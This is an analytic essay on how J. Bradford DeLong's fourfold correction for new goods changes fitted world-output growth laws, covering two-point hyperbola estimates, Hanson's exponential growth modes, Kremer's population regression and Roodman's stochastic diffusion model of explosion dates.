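The correction raises the growth rate of DeLong's preferred series by 0.69 percentage points in 1800 and doesn't raise it further after that, so all the acceleration it adds occurs in 1800.

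He published levels of output, so the growth rates below, and every exponent and date derived from them, are new calculations from his table. Each rate is the change in the natural logarithm of output over the period, divided by the number of years.

| Period | Ex-Nordhaus growth a year | Preferred growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.065% | 0.065% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 1500–1800 | 0.365% | 0.365% |
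| 1800–1850 | 0.75% | 1.44% |
| 1850–1900 | 1.55% | 2.24% |
| 1900–1950 | 1.93% | 2.62% |
| 1950–2000 | 3.92% | 4.61% |

The correction accounts for nearly half of growth in the preferred column in 1800–1850, but only 15% in 1950–2000. Between those half-centuries, growth rises by 3.18 percentage points in both columns, which is a 5.2-fold rise in the ex-Nordhaus column but only a 3.2-fold rise in the preferred one. Across the break, from 1500–1800 to 1800–1850, growth almost quadruples in the preferred column but only doubles in the ex-Nordhaus column.

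Two periods are enough for a rough estimate of B, which is the logarithm of the ratio between their growth rates divided by the logarithm of the ratio between their outputs. A period's output can be taken as the geometric mean of output in its first and last years. In the ex-Nordhaus column, output rises 18.3-fold, from $784 billion in 1800–1850 to $14,350 billion in 1950–2000, while growth rises 5.24-fold. So B is ln 5.24/ln 18.3, or 0.57. Counted from 1975, the middle of the later period, the time left is 1/(0.57 × 0.0392), or 45 years, which gives 2020.

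In the preferred column, growth rises only 3.21-fold while output rises 51.5-fold. B is 0.30, and with 73 years left, the explosion comes in 2048. The correction almost halves B and delays the explosion by 28 years, as expected from the rule for a constant addition to growth.

Then move the earlier period back, and keep 1950–2000 as the later one.

| Earlier period | B, ex-Nordhaus | B, preferred | Date, ex-Nordhaus | Date, preferred |
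|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1850 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 2020 | 2048 |
| 1500–1800 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 2014 | 2016 |
| 1–1000 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 2006 | 2007 |
| 10,000 BCE–1 CE | 0.63 | 0.56 | 2015 | 2014 |

The correction lowers B in every row. It moves the date by 28 years if the comparison starts in 1800–1850, and by at most about two years if it starts earlier. With the earliest starting period, the date becomes slightly earlier. Roodman also found a lower B and an earlier date when he refitted his model to DeLong's figures, although switching to those figures changes more than the correction.

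The reason is that a long sample contains the break and a sample starting in 1800 does not. Between 1–1000 and 1950–2000, the correction raises the total growth of output, measured in logarithms, by 24%, and raises the growth rate at the end by 18%. A factor that rose as a power of output would raise both by the same percentage and leave the date unchanged, and DeLong's factor comes close to that when measured over about a thousand years. The near-match is a coincidence of his numbers. A tenfold correction would have raised total growth by a larger percentage than the final rate, and a correction confined to the last few decades would have raised the final rate by the larger percentage.

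Fitting the two sides of the break separately gives, from 1500–1800 to 1800–1850, a B of 0.98 without the correction and 1.51 with it. From 1800–1850 to 1950–2000, B is 0.57 without the correction and 0.30 with it. A forecaster in 1850 with only the earlier pair of periods would have expected the explosion in 1961 using the ex-Nordhaus column and in 1871 using the preferred one. The correction therefore makes growth look much more explosive up to 1850 and much less explosive after 1800.

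### The choice of sample and measure

AI Impacts found that the projected date of the growth explosion depends on the period used, even without any correction. Using the ex-Nordhaus figures, it calculated that growth from about the year 0 to 500 implied an explosion between 1700 and 2000, growth from 500 to 1000 implied one around 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 implied one in the later twentieth century. A sixth-century setback or a fourteenth-century plague changes the growth rate for a few hundred years, and when growth is under a tenth of a percent a year, a small change in the rate greatly changes the time left until the explosion.

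The end of the sample matters as much. Most of the explosion dates in the table have passed without world output becoming infinite, partly because the 1950–2000 average hides a slowdown. Ex-Nordhaus growth was 4.56% a year in 1950–1975 and 3.29% in 1975–2000, and preferred growth fell from 5.25% to 3.98%. Fitting the equation to only those two quarter-centuries gives a negative B and no explosion, with or without the correction. Averaging over the fifty years produces a fitted economy that is still accelerating in 1975, when actual growth had stopped accelerating.

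The correction applies to output per person, so it has a larger effect there than on total output, which also includes population growth. Output per person grew by 0.17% a year in 1800–1850 in the ex-Nordhaus column and by 0.86% in the preferred column. Two-point estimates from 1800–1850 to 1950–2000 give a B of 1.59 without the correction and 0.45 with it, and the date when the equation gives infinite output per person moves from 2005 to 2054. Roodman thinks the equation suits output per person less well, because an economy invests its total output, not its output per person, in further growth. The per-person figures still explain how the correction can seem hardly to matter in one chart and to remove most of the acceleration in another.

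The preferred series is more explosive than the ex-Nordhaus series by some measures but not by others. Its growth rate is higher at the end of the data and rises more from 1500–1800 to 1950–2000, by 4.25 percentage points against 3.56. The rise since 1800–1850 is the same in both series, and the preferred series is less explosive by B. The explosion date is the only measure here that takes account of both the level of growth and its acceleration, and it barely changes in the long samples.

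### What two points can't settle

An equation with two unknowns, s and B, always fits two growth rates exactly. The estimates above therefore have no errors to inspect, and they would fit exactly even if history had followed some other law. Roodman explains in his comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* that if a modeller writes output as a curve plus an error and assumes nothing about the errors, every curve fits, because the error term takes up whatever is left over. The modeller needs an assumption, such as independent errors, to reject a curve for being too low for fifty years in a row, for example.

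Estimates of B remain imprecise even with more data. Roodman simulated many histories from a growth law with a known B, sampled each at 36 dates and regressed growth on output, the method closest to the two-point one. The estimates scattered around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.136, which is about half the gap between 0.57 and 0.30 and more than the gap between 0.65 and 0.52. They were also too high by 0.019 on average.

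The explosion date is also hard to fit directly. Johansen and Sornette report that a least-squares fit to such data has many solutions whose errors differ by at most a few percent. In their graphs of world GDP, they fix the date at 2040, 2050 or 2060 and find that the power law describes the data quite satisfactorily each time. A correction that moves the fitted date by two years is far too small to detect in these data.

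The two-point method also treats growth as steady within each period, but a hyperbola's growth rate changes too fast near its end for that to be accurate. A curve with B = 0.57 that explodes in 2020 would grow at 3.9% in 1975 but at an average of 4.4% over 1950–2000. Fitting a hyperbola exactly through three of DeLong's output figures avoids this approximation. Through 1800, 1950 and 2000, the fit gives an explosion in 2030 for the ex-Nordhaus column, with B at 0.50, and in 2054 for the preferred column, with B at 0.28. Through the years 1, 1950 and 2000, it gives 2013 for the ex-Nordhaus column, with B at 0.79, and 2015 for the preferred column, with B at 0.64. These dates are several years later than the two-point method's, but the correction still delays the explosion by decades in the short sample and by a year or two in the long one.

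The figures for the early periods are weak. Maddison's estimates start in 1820, and Roodman worked backwards through DeLong's method and found that the values for 1800 and 1850 are imputed. The dates of 2020 and 2048 therefore depend on a growth rate calculated from two imputed values. Roodman also doubts the growth between the years 1 and 1000. DeLong has output per person rising from $404 to $494, while Maddison's later estimates have it falling from $467 to $453.

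Replacing DeLong's incomes with Maddison's for those two years, but keeping the population figures, lowers growth in 1–1000 from 0.065% to 0.041% a year. B rises from 0.82 to 0.91 without the correction and from 0.69 to 0.76 with it, and both dates come out at about 2003. An error in early growth shifts both columns in the same direction, because the correction doesn't change growth before 1800. The gap between the columns is therefore better established than either date.

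## Hyperbolas and exponential modes fitted to DeLong's figures

Anyone fitting a curve to DeLong's whole table must first choose a column. About a third of the table's dates fall in the two centuries that the new-goods correction changes. AI Impacts used the ex-Nordhaus column. The economist Robin Hanson used DeLong's preferred column to fit a model that replaces the hyperbola with a few long periods of steady growth.

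### Hanson's exponential modes

Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes history as a series of exponential modes, each growing at a constant rate until a faster one overtakes it. The paper uses "De Long's preferred world product time series", so every result includes the fourfold correction.

Hanson changed only DeLong's population figures for dates before 10,000 BCE, which came from a 1960 article. He replaced them with two estimates that fit genetic evidence, 10,000 people in 2 million BCE and half a million in 750,000 BCE. That left 54 data points. He then fitted the curve with the smallest squared errors in the logarithm of output, so that a 10% error counts the same in 5000 BCE as in 1990.

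His simpler model adds up four exponentials. All four are present from the start, and the fast ones matter only once they have grown large enough to notice. His other model combines three exponentials with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is what the old mode would produce and y is what the new one would. The larger a is, the more abruptly the new mode takes over. When a is 1, the formula is a plain sum. Hanson estimates a at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry.

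| Mode | Doubling time, sum | Begins to dominate, sum | Doubling time, CES | Begins to dominate, CES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | | |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson found the 58-year mode hard to interpret. It seems to be there only because a plain sum of exponential modes can't make the Industrial Revolution gradual enough. He prefers the CES model, which doesn't need that mode, has the same number of free parameters as the sum, and has an 8.5% smaller total squared error.

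Hanson gives the average error as 1.8% for the sum of exponential modes, 1.7% for the CES model and 10% for the best hyperbola, which becomes infinite in 2004. These percentages look like averages of the squared errors. If so, the sum typically misses by about 13% and the hyperbola by about a third. The 1.8% can't be the typical distance between the curve and the data, because output in the preferred series rose 2.9-fold in the thousand years before the year 1 and 1.9-fold in the thousand years after it, while a mode that doubles every 860 years rises 2.2-fold in each.

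The comparison favours the exponentials partly because they have eight free parameters and the hyperbola has three. But the hyperbola also fits recent growth badly. With a scale exponent B of 1 or less, it grows by at least 25% a year four years before it reaches infinity, whereas DeLong's preferred output grew by about 4% a year in the late 1990s. The correction for new goods is unlikely to be the cause, because hyperbolas drawn through the figures for the years 1, 1950 and 2000 reach infinity within two years of each other with and without it.

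### A sensitivity check without a published result

Hanson compared the two columns in an earlier draft. Hanson (2000), in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, announced this revised draft on a mailing list in March 2000, and Finney (2000), in *Re*, quoted it at length the next day. One quoted passage introduces a test of the model's sensitivity, using DeLong's series without the "somewhat arbitrary" factor of four, but the quotation stops before the result. The May 2000 version, which gives the figures above, omits the comparison.

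The draft shows the effect of a different change, the revision of the prehistoric population figures. With the older figures, its sum of exponentials had two slow modes, with doubling times of 515,000 and about 135,000 years. The quoted table prints the second figure as 13,000, which must be a misprint, because the same table makes that mode less than four times as fast as the slower one. With the new figures, a single mode of 230,000 years replaced both, while the three later modes stayed at 860, 58 and 15 years. Since changing one end of the series hardly affected the modes at the other end, dropping the correction for new goods should likewise leave the hunting and farming modes almost unchanged.

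The remaining estimates below are calculated from DeLong's two columns and Hanson's published parameters, without a new least-squares fit to all 54 points.

### The industrial mode without the correction

In the sum of exponentials, the industrial mode's 15-year doubling time matches growth in the preferred column between 1950 and 2000, when output doubled every 15.0 years. In the ex-Nordhaus column output doubled every 17.7 years over the same period, so fitting that column would probably slow the industrial mode by roughly that much. The unnamed mode would probably change more, because between 1750 and 1900 output doubled every 48 years in the preferred column and every 71 years in the ex-Nordhaus column.

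In the CES model, the growth rate is a weighted average of the farming rate, 0.08% a year, and the industrial rate, 11% a year, which doubles output every 6.3 years. The weight on industry rises slowly and reaches one half in 2020, when modeled world growth is 5.5% a year. Hanson explains the gap between the 6.3-year doubling time and the observed 15 years by saying that the world is still in the middle of a long transition.

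Finney objected that industry must have outgrown farming long before 2020. Hanson replied in the May version that the old mode can't be literally farming and must include much of the modern economy. He suggests the new mode might be science, because the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750.

Comparing output with what farming alone would have produced shows how much the correction contributes to this mode. The table extends the farming trend from Hanson's CES model to later years and shows how many times output had doubled beyond it.

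| Year | Doublings beyond farming, preferred | Doublings beyond farming, ex-Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1900 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 2000 | 9.1 | 7.2 |

The fourfold correction amounts to two doublings, all of which belong to the industrial mode. It also changes the shape of the growth curve. In the preferred column, the number of doublings rises 2.7-fold in the nineteenth century and 2.3-fold in the twentieth, while in the ex-Nordhaus column the corresponding ratios rise from 2.0 to 2.4. In the CES formula this ratio always falls with time, because growth levels off as industry takes over, and how fast it falls helps to determine the industrial doubling time. So no industrial doubling time can reproduce the rise in the ex-Nordhaus column. The closest fit has an industrial doubling time much shorter than 6.3 years, with growth levelling off far in the future.

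These three dates leave out the slowdown after 1975, which a fit to all the points would include. They still give reason to doubt that the ex-Nordhaus column would yield a precise industrial doubling time, or that it would lengthen the 6.3 years by the same 18% as in the sum.

If the industrial doubling time stays at 6.3 years, choosing a and the transition's halfway date to match output in 1900 and 2000 gives a halfway date of 2026 for the preferred column, close to Hanson's 2020. The ex-Nordhaus column gives 2057.

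World output has grown less since 2000 than either version of Hanson's CES model implies. Roodman notes that GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas Hanson's own parameters imply a 2.7-fold rise and the version matched to DeLong's ex-Nordhaus column implies a 2.25-fold rise. The measured figure has no new-goods correction, but extending DeLong's correction to 2019 at the same yearly rate would raise it only to about 2.3-fold. The ex-Nordhaus version came closer to uncorrected output than Hanson's own parameters did to corrected output.

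### The next mode

Hanson uses the earlier transitions to guess how fast the next growth mode would be. In the CES model, farming was about 240 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 150 times as fast as farming. He also treats the evolution of animal brains as a mode before hunting, since the largest brains doubled in size roughly every 34 million years for 550 million years. Hunting was about 160 times as fast as brain growth. If the next mode is faster than industry by one of these three ratios, the world economy would double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. The abstract of Hanson's December 2000 revision describes a doubling time of days.

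The correction has little effect on that part of the forecast. If the industrial doubling time were 18% longer, the three results would be 1.6, 2.5 and 3.1 weeks. Hanson's choice of model has a much larger effect, since his sum of exponentials gives doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years for the same forecast.

The timing is much more sensitive to the correction. Hanson assumes that the industrial mode will last until it has increased output by as many doublings as an earlier mode did. Farming added 7.6 doublings, hunting 8.9 and brain growth about 16. By his count, industry had added more than 9.2 by 2000, so two of his three dates for the end of the industrial mode had already passed when he published them. Without the correction, industry had added only 7.2, fewer than either farming or hunting.

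| Industry lasts as many doublings as | Hanson's date | Recalculated, preferred | Recalculated, ex-Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 1976 | 1976 | 2008 |
| Hunting | 1996 | 1996 | 2028 |
| Brain growth | 2072 | 2081 | 2113 |

The recalculated columns use the two curves matched to output in 1900 and 2000, both with the 6.3-year industrial doubling time. Removing the correction delays each date by about 32 years. Hanson also counted only the doublings of the industrial term after it becomes dominant, which gave him 2067, 2075 and 2120. Removing the correction would delay those dates by a similar amount, because the count starts from the halfway date.

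A next mode in 2028 would still fit the same kind of forecast, and the comparison with farming still fails, since no such transition happened in 2008. But because of the factor of four, someone who used the preferred column in 2000 would have concluded that the next transition was overdue by two of the three measures. Three or four past modes are also a very small sample for judging how long a mode lasts.

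Hanson tested the method by refitting the models to data up to 1900 and predicting output over the following century. The sum of exponentials predicted a 35-fold rise, compared with 37-fold in the preferred column. The CES model predicted only 22-fold, mainly because it put the halfway date at about 2060. Its industrial doubling time hardly changed, at 6.4 years. Hanson concluded that estimates of growth rates are more reliable than estimates of timing.

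The correction makes this test easier to pass. It raises the annual growth rate by the same amount throughout 1800 to 2000, so a model fitted to data up to 1900 can capture it and extend it through the twentieth century. In the uncorrected (ex-Nordhaus) column, output rose 18.7-fold between 1900 and 2000. The correction doubles that rise, which accounts for about a fifth of the century's corrected growth on a logarithmic scale. Determining whether the sum of exponentials would also have predicted the uncorrected rise would require a new fit to the uncorrected data up to 1900.

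Hanson drew an example of a transition that first becomes noticeable in 2041, a date he picked for illustration. In his example, the economy grows by a larger factor within six years than it did between 2 million BCE and 2040. He doubts that growth modes could keep getting faster without limit, and expects physical limits to apply within a few decades at most. Roodman points out that if they did, the model would reach infinity in a finite time, as a hyperbola does. For example, a mode in which the economy doubles every 2.3 weeks would complete nine doublings in about five months, and a mode 150 times faster would complete nine in less than a day.

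### Fits with an unstated column

Johansen and Sornette obtained DeLong's GDP figures from Hanson and cite his draft, but they don't say which column they used. The Preferred series is the natural guess because Hanson used it for his main results. But he also had the ex-Nordhaus series, and their paper contains no output figures that would identify the column.

Their often-quoted date for a singularity, 2052 plus or minus 10 years, comes from fitting world population, not GDP, with a power law and added oscillations. They used eight versions of the population data with different starting and ending years. The power law without oscillations gave 2078, so the added terms moved the date by more than their stated margin. A fit to the Dow Jones share index similar to the one with oscillations gave 2053. When they left the date free in the GDP and stock-market data, only two American share indexes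 gave results they considered reliable.

For GDP they fixed the date in advance. They list fitted exponents for six share indexes but none for GDP. An exponent for GDP would be hard to interpret anyway, because they fitted the power law to the logarithm of output, so the result depends on the unit of output. They took logarithms partly to reduce the effect of inflation. That is a reason to transform share prices but not DeLong's figures, which are already in 1990 dollars.

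In a rough calculation from DeLong's table, changing the unit of output affects the exponent more than changing the column does. With the singularity fixed at 2050, the line through the years 1 and 2000 has an exponent of −0.35 in the preferred column and −0.25 in the ex-Nordhaus column when output is in billions of dollars, and −0.08 and −0.06 when it is in single dollars. A fit to output itself, with the same singularity date and years, gives a B of 0.48 for the preferred column and 0.59 for the ex-Nordhaus column.

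Roodman lists a third work that used DeLong's data, Dolgonosov's *Knowledge production and world population dynamics* (2016). He doesn't say which column it used, and he adds that works reporting fits of this kind describe their methods imprecisely and seem to give no standard errors. Dolgonosov's main results concern population. His model explains hyperbolic population growth by the production of knowledge, and also allows for departures from hyperbolic growth. In the model, future population depends on the share of new knowledge that is technological, which he estimates at no more than 0.1 today. If that share stays constant, the model projects that population will peak at 9 billion in the middle of this century and fall to 5 billion or fewer over several centuries.

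None of these is an exponent or an explosion date for GWP, so Dolgonosov's main results can't be used to test the correction for new goods. DeLong's population figures are also the same with or without it.

### A population fit that needs no price index

Population figures don't depend on how new goods are valued, so they offer a check on the claim that growth accelerated. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, assumes that a larger population has more potential inventors and that one person's use of an invention doesn't stop others from using it. Kremer adds the Malthusian assumption that technology limits population, so better technology mostly leads to more people. The growth rate of population should then be proportional to its size, which means a B of 1.

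Kremer tested this by regressing the growth rate between successive population estimates on the level of population. According to Roodman, the estimate of B for the series up to 1960 is 1.22, with a standard error of 0.112, which puts it about two standard errors above 1 and far above zero. Kremer also compared societies that had no technological contact with one another, and found that those with larger initial populations had faster technological change and faster population growth. This test doesn't depend on fitting a curve to a single world population series.

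Roodman doubts the regression's precision. A shock to population in one decade changes the population's size, and so its growth, in every later decade, but Kremer's method treats the errors in different intervals as independent, with the same variance. The true process probably produces more extreme outcomes than the method allows for, so the standard error may be too small. A regression like this also can't easily distinguish a hyperbola from Hanson's modes, because a population that grew at one constant rate until 1800 and at a higher constant rate afterwards would still give a positive B.

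Kremer's result is informative about output before 1800 because, if income per person barely changes, output is proportional to population and has the same B. But it isn't independent support for DeLong's early figures, which DeLong calculated from Kremer's population series. A hyperbola fitted to the early part of either column is therefore largely a fit to Kremer's population figures, converted to dollars.

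After 1800, income per person rose, so output no longer grew in proportion to population. Between 1500 and 1960, ex-Nordhaus output rose as the 1.86 power of population and preferred output as the 2.43 power. Dividing Kremer's B by these powers gives the B that output would have if the relationship held throughout, which is 0.65 without the correction for new goods and 0.50 with it. The population data are the same in both cases and don't measure how much richer each person became, so they can't show which value is right.

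The explosion date from the population fit doesn't carry over to output either. Population grew by 1.8% a year in the 1950s, which together with a B of 1.22 puts the explosion at about 2000, but the growth rate peaked in the 1960s. Output per person kept rising, so the population fit's failure soon after its data ended is weak evidence of when a fit to output would fail.

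## Roodman's stochastic fit and the series it rejects

Roodman's model, which he wrote in June 2020 and posted on arXiv in May 2026, treats plagues, wars and other shocks as part of the growth process, so they change growth for generations afterwards. The hyperbolas and exponential modes fitted to DeLong's figures are smooth curves, and the errors around them have no effect on later years. Roodman fitted his model to a GWP series without a new-goods correction, then refitted it to DeLong's figures as a check.

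### Reinvestment, depreciation and chance

The model gives the change in output over a very short time:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + v·Y^(1+B/2)·dW

Here Y is output and dt is a short length of time. Dividing everything by Y gives the growth rate, which has three parts. Reinvestment of output in people, equipment and ideas adds s·Y^B, the hyperbolic law of the earlier sections. Depreciation subtracts a constant percentage, δ (delta), because equipment wears out and people forget skills. The third part is random, where dW is a tiny step, as likely to go up as down, and v sets the size of the steps.

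The table shows the size of each part at three dates, calculated from Roodman's preferred estimates.

| Year | GWP (1990 dollars) | Reinvestment | Depreciation | Typical random deviation in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | $1.6 billion | +0.019% | −0.003% | 0.5 points |
| 1500 | $274 billion | +0.33% | −0.003% | 2.2 points |
| 2019 | $73.6 trillion | +7.1% | −0.003% | 10 points |

Random steps partly cancel over time. In 1500 the typical deviation in growth is 2.2 percentage points for a single year but only about 0.2 points for the average over a century, which is less than reinvestment contributes.

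The random term grows with output in a fixed way that Roodman chose because it keeps the equation solvable. He warns that this choice may distort the fit's estimate of the role of chance in economic history. The last row of the table suggests that it does. A deviation of 10 points a year would make booms and slumps of that size routine, but in his annual data since 1950, world growth never fell below −0.7% or rose above 7.3%.

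The equation does not require growth to accelerate. B can be zero or negative, and if s is zero, growth fluctuates around a constant rate. Roodman tested that constant-rate version against the full model and rejected it decisively in every sample.

### Computing a likelihood from uneven dates

The gaps between dates in the GWP series range from 5,000 years at the start to nine years at the end. A regression like Kremer's applies the same equation to every gap. Roodman shows that the right equation depends on the length of the gap, because a shock in one interval affects the next. For ten-year growth, the regression uses the ten-year version of its rule, but applying the five-year version twice gives a different equation.

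A diffusion, a process built from infinitely many infinitely small random steps, avoids this. The same four parameters determine what can happen in a week or in a millennium. The probabilities are usually hard to work out, but Roodman gets around this by substituting X = Y^(−B). Without chance or depreciation, X falls in a straight line and reaches zero on the explosion date. With them, X follows a process that William Feller solved in 1951 and that finance researchers later adopted as the Cox-Ingersoll-Ross model. This process has an exact formula for the probability distribution of X after any number of years, given its starting value.

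Under the preferred estimates, output of $274 billion in 1500 corresponds to an X of 0.0451. Over the next century X should fall by about 0.0071, to 0.0380, with a standard deviation of 0.0051. The median forecast for 1600 is about $374 billion, with roughly a two-in-three chance of a value between $300 billion and $490 billion. Roodman's figure for 1600 is $350 billion, and the likelihood of that observation is the height of the probability curve at $350 billion. For the step from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, the same formula applies, with 5,000 years in place of 100.

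The fitting program searches for the values of the four parameters that maximize the sum of the logarithms of these likelihoods. Older observations get less weight because they are less certain, and the earliest get about a third of the weight of modern ones.

In the simulations where the regression's estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.136, the diffusion's estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05 and no detectable bias. This is the best case for the diffusion, since Roodman generated the histories from the same equation he then fitted to them.

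Roodman hoped that adding randomness to the model would make an explosion possible but not inevitable. He reports in his essay on the results that it made almost no difference. Starting from GWP in 2019, the fitted model puts the chance that output never explodes at about 1 in 10^69. That figure reflects how strongly the fitted equation accelerates and doesn't account for the chance that the equation is wrong.

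### A series without new goods

Roodman took income per person from Maddison's later estimates for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 to 2010, with newer figures for Western Europe. He used $400 for 10,000 BCE and earlier, and extended the series to 2019 with growth rates from the International Monetary Fund. His population figures before 1500 come from the atlas by McEvedy and Jones.

Roodman left out the fourfold correction because it starts in 1800. He argues that product quality and variety also improved in many places between 800 and 1800, and that nobody knows by how much, so he makes no adjustment. This is a good argument against a correction with such an abrupt start, but a weaker one for making no correction, since it implies that the uncorrected series is wrong before 1800 as well as after.

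Roodman also rejected DeLong's Malthusian calculation of incomes before 1820, because DeLong took a relationship from a period when much of the world was escaping the Malthusian trap and applied it to millennia when people were still in the trap. When Roodman reconstructed the calculation, he also found that DeLong had paired income in 1800 with population growth over the next fifty years, but income in 1960 with growth over the next five. DeLong also smoothed early population growth by averaging three neighbouring intervals without weighting them by length. For the year 1, this gives the 13 years from 1 to 14 as much influence as the two centuries before them.

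DeLong's income estimates also differ from the figures Maddison later published, both during the first millennium and after it. Between 1000 and 1500, income per person rises 4% by DeLong's method and 25% in Maddison's estimates.

Roodman fills the gaps between Maddison's dates by assuming that income rises and falls with population. This method has its own weakness, because it makes income per person fall from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, although historians think the survivors of the Black Death in Europe became better off.

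### Four versions of the sample

Roodman fitted the model with and without the three dates before 10,000 BCE, and with either annual or ten-yearly data after 1950. Standard errors are in brackets.

| First date | Data after 1950 | Observations | B | Median explosion date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | Annual | 100 | 0.518 (0.028) | 2060 (9 years) |
| 1 million BCE | Every ten years | 38 | 0.630 (0.041) | 2041 (7 years) |
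| 10,000 BCE | Annual | 97 | 0.429 (0.042) | 2073 (14 years) |
| 10,000 BCE | Every ten years | 35 | 0.552 (0.049) | 2047 (8 years) |

He mildly prefers the last row. Starting in 10,000 BCE avoids applying one growth law to people before and after the evolution of language. Using ten-yearly data avoids a bias from business cycles. Output tends to grow slowly after a boom lifts it above trend, and in annual data this looks like evidence that growth falls as output rises, which biases B downwards.

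Changing the spacing of the postwar data, while using the same underlying GWP figures, moves B by 0.11 or 0.12 and the explosion date by 19 or 26 years. The standard error of 0.05 therefore leaves out much of the uncertainty, and a new-goods correction that moved B by less than 0.1 would have a smaller effect than the choice of spacing.

The model fitted to the million-year sample with annual data implies a 97.8% chance that humanity's output never takes off. In that fit, reinvestment offsets depreciation when output reaches $77 million, but output in 1 million BCE was only about $50 million in Roodman's series. In the preferred fit, the break-even level is $69 million, far below the starting output of $1.6 billion, so depreciation hardly matters.

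The same model fits other series less well. For world population since 10,000 BCE, B is 0.558, about half of what Kremer's regression gave, and the median explosion date is 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. Roodman attributes the late date to the fall in birth rates since the 1960s. For GWP per person, B is 1.70 and the date is 2028. But when that fit is simulated from 10,000 BCE, the median path explodes around 6800 BCE. The new-goods correction changes output per person, the series this model describes worst.

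### DeLong's figures in the same model

To check how much his income estimates mattered, Roodman ended his own series at 2000, the last year in DeLong's table, and fitted the model to both series.

| Series, 10,000 BCE to 2000 | B | Median explosion date |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman's | 0.595 | 2031 |
| DeLong's | 0.517 | 2022 |

DeLong's figures give a lower B and an earlier date. The paper doesn't say which of DeLong's columns it uses, but its stated purpose is only to test the method of filling in incomes, which would be a reason to choose the ex-Nordhaus column. Roodman's two published numbers already suggest an answer, and the file he used should settle the question. His code and data are public on the GitHub account droodman.

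Given B, one can estimate the explosion date by choosing s so that the equation reproduces the total growth in the series, weighting the dates as Roodman does. For his own series at B = 0.595, this shortcut gives 2030, a year from his result. For DeLong's preferred column at B = 0.517, it gives 2023, a year from the reported 2022. For the ex-Nordhaus column at the same B, it gives 2045, and B would have to be above 0.6 to reach 2022. So Roodman almost certainly used figures that include the fourfold correction. These could be DeLong's preferred column or the one with constant income before 1500, which has the same correction and gives nearly the same date.

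Even so, the comparison doesn't isolate the correction. Switching to DeLong's table also brings in his income estimates for years before 1820, the imputed values for 1800 and 1850, Kremer's population figures, a different set of dates and a higher estimate of GWP in 2000 ($41.0 trillion instead of $36.8 trillion).

The two-point method from the section on hyperbolic growth can separate some of these effects. Comparing growth in 10,000 BCE–1 CE with growth in 1950–2000 gives a B of 0.645 for Roodman's series, 0.632 for the ex-Nordhaus column and 0.561 for the preferred column. B falls by 0.084 from the first to the last, close to the 0.078 in Roodman's test. The new-goods correction accounts for 0.071 of that fall, which suggests that it is the main reason for the lower B.

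The earlier date is harder to explain. The two-point method doesn't reproduce the nine-year shift, because it puts all three explosions in 2014 or 2015. The shortcut gives 2028 for the ex-Nordhaus column if that column's B is 0.595, as in Roodman's series. The correction would then be responsible for about five of the nine years. But Roodman doesn't report an estimate of B for that column, and each reduction of 0.01 in it delays the date by about two years. Answering the question directly would require fitting the full model to both DeLong columns at the same dates. This wouldn't take much work, because Tom Davidson, Roodman's colleague at Open Philanthropy, has written a Python notebook that repeats the fit and lets users change it.

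A lower B also affects a separate question, whether new ideas are getting harder to find. If conventional inputs have constant returns and technology raises the productivity of all of them equally, Roodman shows that B implies a figure for returns to research:

φ ≈ 2B − 1/(2B)

φ (phi) is the percentage by which a dollar of research spending becomes more productive when the level of technology rises by 1%. It is zero when B is 0.5. Roodman's preferred B implies a φ of 0.20, with a standard error of 0.18, and he concludes that returns have been roughly constant over the long run. In the two fits that end in 2000, φ is 0.35 for his own series and 0.07 for DeLong's corrected series. The corrected series therefore suggests that past discoveries have done less to make research easier than Roodman's series implies.

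### Lowering early output gradually

Another of Roodman's tests is closer to a new-goods correction that builds up slowly, although he designed it to check for errors in ancient data. He borrowed a measure of uncertainty, h, from HYDE, a database of past population and land use. It falls from 1 (100% uncertainty) in 10,000 BCE to 0.75 in the year 1, 0.25 in 1700, 0.05 in 1900 and 0.01 in 2000. He multiplied GWP in each year by e^(−h), which lowers early output by much more than recent output, and refitted the model. He then repeated the test with e^h.

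The table compares the first adjustment with DeLong's correction. Both are scaled to equal 1 in 2000, which affects neither B nor the date.

| Year | Roodman's e^(−h) | DeLong's correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 1500 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| 1800 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 1900 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 2000 | 1 | 1 |

Lowering early output reduces B from 0.552 to 0.492 and moves the explosion date from 2047 to 2050. Increasing it raises B to 0.616 and moves the date to 2043. Roodman concludes that errors of this kind don't matter much.

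Both e^(−h) and DeLong's series lower B, but DeLong's series brings the explosion date nearer while e^(−h) pushes it back. The time left is 1/(B·g). DeLong's correction adds 0.69 percentage points a year to growth at the end of the data, which raises g enough to bring the date nearer despite the lower B. The e^(−h) adjustment adds only 0.04 points a year in the twentieth century, so g hardly changes and the lower B delays the explosion. Its largest proportional effect is between the years 1 and 1700, when it adds about 0.03 points a year to growth of less than 0.1%.

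This test covers only part of the range of possible new-goods corrections. The e^(−h) factor adds about 15% to output growth between 1800 and 2000, while DeLong's correction adds 300%.

### Fast industrial growth and the slowdown since 1960

A diffusion gives a probability for every observation, so Roodman could check how unusual each one was. If the model is right, the observations should be spread evenly over the percentiles of their predicted distributions, with no pattern from one date to the next. His preferred fit passes a test of even spread (p = 0.49), though he cautions that 35 observations may be too few for the test to detect a poor fit. It fails the test for patterns (p = 0.007). Both fits with annual data fail both tests.

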